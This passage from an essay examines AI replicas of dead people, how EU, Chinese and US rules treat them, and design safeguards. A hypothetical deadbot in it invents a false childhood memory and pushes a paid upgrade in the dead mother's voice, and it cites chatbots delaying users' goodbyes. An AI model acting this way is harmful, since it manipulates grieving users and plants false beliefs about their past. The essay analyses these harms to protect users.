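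Pondering AI's episode *Technical Morality with John Danaher* reports that Danaher has declined to make a digital duplicate of himself, and it emphasizes how hard it is to limit the risks once a duplicate is released. A dead person cannot decline when relatives make a replica of them.

### Are deadbots a kind of medicine?

Lindemann wants regulators to classify deadbots as medical devices for people with prolonged grief disorder. Makers would have to prove that their bots help these patients and do no harm. Lindemann bases the proposal on an account of successful grief in which a bereaved person is at first torn between a world that still contains the dead person and one that does not, and eventually accepts the second. A daughter who can text with a bot that imitates her dead father could put off accepting his death. Lindemann fears that such bots could disrupt the grief of people who would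 otherwise have recovered, but thinks they may help some people who already have the disorder.

Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe share some of these fears. They expect some users to regain stability and others to become compulsive. But they deny that there is a single standard of healthy mourning, or a clear line between therapeutic use and harmful entanglement. Talking to the dead may fit one community's rituals and seem like sacrilege to another. They also question whether technical regulators have the legitimacy to settle moral questions about death. They think too much regulation could stifle useful services and too little could make exploitation normal.

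*Never say goodbye* (2026) argues that AI grief technologies, and documentaries about them, rely on ideas of "normal" grief and turn grief into a technical problem. The paper criticizes the technology, but Lindemann's proposal could have a similar effect, since a medical device needs a condition to treat.

Anne Clark's family is a good test of the disagreement. Anne wanted the replica, and her relatives use it to hear her stories. If none of them has prolonged grief disorder, a device approved only to treat it would not be meant for them. Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe's position gives no reason to call the family's mourning unhealthy.

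Lindemann is right that a company selling a bot as a treatment for grief should have to show that it works. Her case for restricting every deadbot is weaker, because it depends on an untested prediction that deadbots will keep people from accepting a death. People also don't need a doctor's approval to do other things that could interfere with grief, such as visiting a medium every week.

We can recognize some harms even though there is no universal standard for mourning. If Stella wants to stop talking to Jean's replica and cannot, she is doing badly by her own standards.

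## Which laws and design rules protect users?

As of December 2026, people who use replicas have some legal protection against manipulation but almost none against false memories. China has the most detailed rules, the European Union has vaguer bans with much larger fines, and the United States has a patchwork of state laws. All three require some companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but people who order a deadbot of a relative already know that.

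An imaginary case makes the laws easier to compare. Irene gives a company her late mother's messages and voice notes, and the company makes a deadbot from them. Two months later, the deadbot produces a story about Irene and her mother sheltering from the rain at a seaside fair, which never happened. A week later, when Irene says goodnight, it replies in her mother's voice that they could see each other if she bought the video upgrade, and she pays €200. A law could restrict copying the mother, inventing the memory of the fair or selling the upgrade this way.

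### The EU bans manipulation that does significant harm

Two relevant bans in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, have applied since February 2025. One covers manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". Both apply only if the AI materially distorts someone's behavior and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

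The company could not defend itself just by saying that nobody had told the deadbot to sell this way. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* expect providers to take proportionate measures, before a chatbot goes on sale, to stop it from manipulating users and causing significant harm. But €200 is probably too little to count as significant harm. This threshold may keep regulators from acting even if Irene bought many more upgrades, because grief-related harms build up gradually and are hard to quantify, as *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* points out.

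It is also unsettled whether bereavement is a "specific social or economic situation". The Act's preamble gives extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority as examples. Grief is usually more temporary, but a company that stores what a mourner confides to it each night may have more power over her than most businesses have over their poorest customers.

Neither ban fits the invented fair. Both concern distorted behavior, and so far Irene has only acquired a false belief about her childhood.

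An older law, the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, may be more useful to Irene. Under it, a sale can be illegally aggressive if the trader knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgment. A mother's death seems to qualify. Irene would have to show that the pressure was likely to make a customer like her buy something she otherwise wouldn't have, but she wouldn't have to prove that it did her significant harm. The Commission's guidelines confirm that consumer law still applies to AI systems, though there seems to be no court decision applying it to a deadbot.

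### What an AI label adds

Since August 2, 2026, providers in the EU have also had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that users must get this information by their first interaction, unless it is obvious. It is probably obvious to Irene. If the company shows her a notice anyway, she could see it two months before she hears about the fair.

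Providers must also put a machine-readable mark in synthetic audio, images, video and text. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

This mark could help families in the long run. A grandson who finds a recording of Irene's mother in 2060 might be able to check whether it is synthetic. But he could not learn from the mark whether the fair ever took place, because the same voice clone reading one of the mother's real letters aloud would carry the same mark.

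The AI Act also requires "deployers", the people and organizations that use an AI system, to label deepfakes, but it exempts purely personal use. Irene could therefore play a clip of the deadbot at a family party without a label. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update European Commission adopts guidelines on Article 50 transparency* explains that the definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video, so it excludes text-only deadbots.

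*The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* suggests that labels may also protect companies, because a company sued over psychological harm could cite its labels as evidence that it had acted reasonably.

### China dropped a ban on imitating older users' relatives

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025). Article 13 would have banned services that simulate the relatives of elderly users, or other people with a specific relationship to those users. It made no exception for users who wanted such a replica.

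The final rules came into force on July 15, 2026, without this ban. According to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of the full text by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, companies must instead guide elderly users toward healthy use, warn them prominently about risks and respond promptly when they ask for help. Another article of the rules encourages companies to develop companionship for the elderly.

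The final text keeps a ban on virtual relatives but applies it to minors. Article 14 forbids companies to offer minors virtual relatives or partners, whereas the draft would have let minors use emotional companions with a guardian's consent.

Dropping the ban for the elderly is defensible, because age alone is a poor guide to who needs protection. A healthy 75-year-old widow may understand a deadbot better than a younger person with dementia. But the final rules make no special provision for people who cannot understand what a replica is.

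The draft would have prevented a company from selling the mother in Shandong an AI version of her son. The final rules allow the sale but require the company to tell her she is talking to AI, and that disclosure would have ended the family's deception. But if Zhang performed the calls himself, the rules might not apply to him, because they cover AI services and she was talking to a human.

Irene would have more protection in China than in the EU. Companies there must not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests, even if the harm is not significant. They also must not pander to users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, without continuing the conversation to keep the user there. This would cover the promise of "one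 more thing", the tactic that worked best in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. A sales pitch in reply to "goodnight" probably breaks the same rule.

China's penalties are much smaller than Europe's. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations, and up to 200,000 yuan if a violation harms someone's health. The maximum fine equals what 20 customers would pay for Super Brain's most expensive video avatar. Regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a bigger threat.

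The Chinese rules don't cover the invented fair either. The draft mentioned "misleading information" as one way to push users into unreasonable decisions, but the final text does not. Even the draft would have applied only if the story had led Irene to make an unreasonable decision.

### American rules for companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* notes that these laws focus on features that sustain a relationship, such as emotional prompting, rather than on whose identity the software imitates. They could therefore cover deadbots, although neither law mentions the dead.

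New York requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and a reminder every three hours for users the company knows are minors. Both states also require a plan for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. These plans could save lives, but neither law would stop the deadbot from selling the upgrade or inventing the fair.

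General laws against deceptive advertising might protect users more. If the company had promised Irene a chance to "relive your mother's real memories", the fair would be evidence that the product did not match its description. A careful company could avoid this by promising only a conversation inspired by her mother.

### Laws that protect the person copied

Other laws protect the person whose face or voice a replica uses. On September 7, 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidelines under which making a recognizable replica of someone without consent infringes that person's rights (Beijing Review, *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes*, 2026).

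The dead get less protection than the living. In China, relatives can seek damages if someone harms a dead person's name, image or reputation by making or using an unauthorized replica, according to Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination*. Cheng (2025) had already found a basis for such claims in the country's Civil Code.

If Irene's deadbot invented an affair, her brother might be able to sue over the damage to their mother's reputation. He would have a much weaker case over the tender story about the fair, because it damages nobody's reputation. Unfortunately, tender stories are also the ones a mourner is least likely to question.

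The brother would also have to find out about the story. *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026) reports that under the guidelines, AI companies can avoid paying compensation if they promptly delete infringing content after receiving a notice. This can work for a public video, but in a private conversation there is usually nobody to send the notice.

Another set of Chinese rules, on "digital virtual humans", is still a proposal. GDN Online reports that the April 2026 draft would require consent to use someone's personal information to make a virtual human, and a prominent "digital human" label. CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) adds that companies would have to suspend or end any service that posed a significant risk and deregister the virtual human. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity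 regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* lists May 6 as the end of the public consultation.

In the United States, California and New York let the heirs of some dead celebrities control the use of their likeness. These laws would not cover Irene's mother if she was a nurse whose likeness had no commercial value. The proposed NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance, which heirs could hold for up to 70 years after a death. In 2025 the Danish government proposed a similar right lasting 50 years after death. It applies to sharing realistic imitations with the public, so it probably would not cover a private deadbot.

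European data protection law mostly stops applying when a person dies, though France lets people leave instructions for how their data is handled after death, and Italy lets heirs exercise some of a dead person's rights. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that interfering with a dead relative's memory can violate the rights of the living, but "memory" here means the dead person's reputation, not what relatives remember.

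Laws of this kind can't protect Irene from a deadbot of her mother. If heirs control a dead woman's likeness, Irene may be the one who gives the company permission. Even her mother's written consent would not protect Irene from manipulation. Protecting both women takes separate rules, because a rule against manipulation would not help a mother who never wanted a replica.

| Rule | Status | Copying the mother | Inventing the fair | Selling in her voice |
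|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on manipulation | In force | Not covered | Not covered unless it distorts behavior and does significant harm | Banned if the harm is significant |
| EU duties to disclose and mark AI | In force | Not covered | Marked as AI output, not as false | Not covered |
| EU consumer law | In force | Not covered | Covered only if it helps to sell something | Probably banned |
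| China's rules on emotional AI services | In force | Covered if it infringes her rights | Not covered unless it leads to a harmful decision | Probably banned |
| China's court guidelines | In force | Covered if unauthorized and damaging | Covered only if it damages her reputation | Not covered unless it damages her reputation |
| New York and California laws on companions | In force | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
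| California and New York laws on dead celebrities | In force | Not covered, since she was not famous | Not covered | Not covered |
| NO FAKES Act | Proposed | Would need permission | Not covered | Not covered |

### Why false memory falls through the gaps

Most of these rules depend on a complaint or a visible loss. Irene can see €200 leaving her account, but if she comes to believe the false memory of the fair, she won't know she has anything to complain about. Regulators would have to look for such errors themselves.

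A regulator could run an audit like the one De Freitas and colleagues carried out on farewells. The regulator could make replicas of living volunteers, ask each replica 200 questions about the past and have the volunteer mark every invented event. The audit would show which products invent the most, but not how many users form false memories.

China requires companies to submit a safety assessment before launching an emotional AI service, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The listed topics include responses to users in crisis, protection of the elderly and handling of complaints. They do not include whether the service makes false statements about real people, but a test for this could be added to the assessment.

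### Keeping records apart from inventions

A company could reduce the risk without waiting for a law. A language model does not record which details it made up, but a second program could compare each statement about the past with the mother's messages. It could label supported statements "from her records" and the others "made up by AI". Irene would then see at once that nothing in the records supports the statement about the fair.

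The checking program would make mistakes. Suppose a replica makes 100 statements about the past, 70 from records and 30 invented, and the program classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It would mark 66 statements as "from her records", and three of those would be invented.

3 ÷ (63 + 3) = 5%

So 5% of the statements with this mark would be inventions, compared with 30% of all the replica's statements. But Irene would have more reason to believe those three inventions because they carried the mark. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar problem with news headlines in 2020. When some false headlines carried warnings, people became more likely to believe false ones without a warning. A safer design would show the original message next to the statement, so that Irene could check whether the message mentioned a fair.

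The company could also stop the deadbot from mentioning events that aren't in the records and let it improvise everything else. The deadbot could ask about Irene's day in her mother's style, but if Irene asked about a holiday that the records didn't mention, it would say that it didn't know. Users would probably still find it almost as comforting, since Manning and colleagues' participants cared more about emotional fit than factual accuracy. But it would disappoint some users, who come to a replica to ask what they never asked the person in life.

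### Speaking about the dead

A replica can also talk about the dead in the third person, like Manning and colleagues' family archivist. It could not pose as Irene's mother to beg her to stay or recommend an upgrade. It could still make up the story about the fair, but Irene would hear it from software that claimed to know her mother, and might find it easier to doubt.

It is unknown whether a third-person replica would prevent false memories, because nobody seems to have compared it with a first-person one in a memory test. It would be less appealing, since most of the Colorado participants preferred the first-person replica. A company could make the third-person version the default and let users switch, so they would at least be choosing the riskier version deliberately.

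### A halo and a chosen level of deception

In their 2020 paper on realism, Slater and colleagues suggested giving virtual people a visible sign, such as a halo. At a family gathering in virtual reality, a halo could distinguish a replica of a dead grandmother from the living relatives who joined as avatars. Catching an impostor who controlled a living relative's avatar would still require an identity check, because the software would correctly treat that avatar as a human user's and give it no halo.

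A halo stays in view throughout the meeting, so it may be more likely than a notice shown beforehand to become part of the user's memory of the meeting. But users may stop noticing it after a few visits. Petiot and colleagues' proposed test of visual cues in augmented reality could be adapted to find out.

Slater and colleagues also suggested letting users choose how much deception they would accept. For a deadbot, the strictest setting could allow only recorded words, the middle one could allow new sentences but no invented events, and the loosest could allow anything the model generated. Irene might accept an invented opinion about her new haircut but not an invented childhood. Someone choosing in the first weeks of grief may want the loosest setting and regret it later, so the company should ask again after a few months.

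### Limits on age, selling and time

An age limit would protect children who can't yet understand death or check a replica's stories. The evidence is too limited to show that a complete ban is necessary, but China's ban on virtual relatives for minors still lets dying parents leave recordings, since a recording doesn't simulate a relationship. Enforcing the ban requires age checks, which take away some of adults' privacy. After China's rules took effect, several chatbots began requiring proof of identity, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

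A ban on advertising in the replica's voice would be easier to follow. The company could email prices, renewal notices and offers in its own name, and Irene could still buy the upgrade. None of the laws discussed here includes such a ban.

Existing time limits are mostly reminders. China requires one after every two hours of continuous use, which would have come too late for Rebecca Nolan, who was already distressed an hour and a half into the conversation with her father's replica. Someone who talked to a replica for 90 minutes every evening would never see the reminder:

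1.5 hours × 30 evenings = 45 hours a month

A weekly total would catch this, but long use alone doesn't show that a replica is doing harm. Users would probably benefit more from setting their own limit in advance and having to wait a day before raising it. Li and Lan found that some users already limit how often they use a deadbot or how deeply they immerse themselves in it.

### Retiring a replica

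A replica can end because the user wants to stop, the company closes it, or other relatives object. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want makers to offer a dignified way to retire a deadbot, possibly with a digital funeral.

Some Chinese users recently lost their companions because of the new rules. Alibaba shut down the companion feature of its chatbot Qianwen on July 15. ByteDance gave users of Doubao's equivalent feature until October 15 to move their data to a sister app before it was permanently deleted. Most of Li and Lan's participants had made their deadbots on Doubao. Those who had used ordinary conversations could presumably keep talking to their deadbots, but anyone who had created a companion character had three months to move the data. There appears to be no study of how mourners coped.

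The Chinese rules require advance notice of a closure where possible, but set no minimum period. A better rule might require 90 days' notice, a free copy of the conversations and voice files, and a chance to say goodbye, as Jang did to the virtual Nayeon.

A company could retire a replica by ending the conversations but keeping the files for a year in case the user changes her mind. She should also be able to delete the files immediately, especially if they contain things she told the replica in confidence. Relatives who never agreed to receive a replica's messages need a separate right to stop those messages, even if the dead person paid for the subscription.

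### Reminders, comfort and forgetting

A permanent on-screen reminder, such as "This is not your mother" beneath every message, could spoil the experience for someone who wants to feel near her mother for ten minutes. But hiding the fact that the replica is an AI can also hurt users. One of Li and Lan's participants, a 20-year-old man who had recreated a friend, was afraid that he would invest his feelings in the chatbot and then be hurt again when he discovered it was "just an AI".

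A reminder can also comfort the user. Another participant was moved when the deadbot apologized that it could hug only "in emptiness", although this also reminded her that her grandmother had no body. Designers could write more reminders like this, but they might work poorly as warnings, because the apology made the conversation more intimate and gave her no reason to doubt what the deadbot said about the past.

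One compromise is to show a warning when the replica makes a claim about the past, but not when it offers affection. Irene would see a clear warning under the story of the fair and none under "I'm proud of you".

Users might forget even that warning. Irene could understand it today and, five years later, remember the rain and the fair but not the words beneath them. Many people confused Pataranutaporn and colleagues' AI-enhanced pictures with the originals even though the pictures were labelled. A warning that identified the invented event might do better, but nobody seems to have tested one on replicas over months or years.

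Irene therefore needs a way to check the memory when it comes back. A searchable record of her conversations would show that the fair first appeared in a message from the deadbot. China's rules give users the right to copy their chat history, and this right may do more against false memories than any of the required notices. But users can also delete the history, which is the best evidence of where a story came from.

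The company could also send her a yearly list of every event the deadbot had mentioned that was not in her mother's records. Reading the list might make the invented events feel more familiar, so each one should be shown with the date of the conversation it came from. She could then ask her brother, if he was still alive, whether he remembered a fair.
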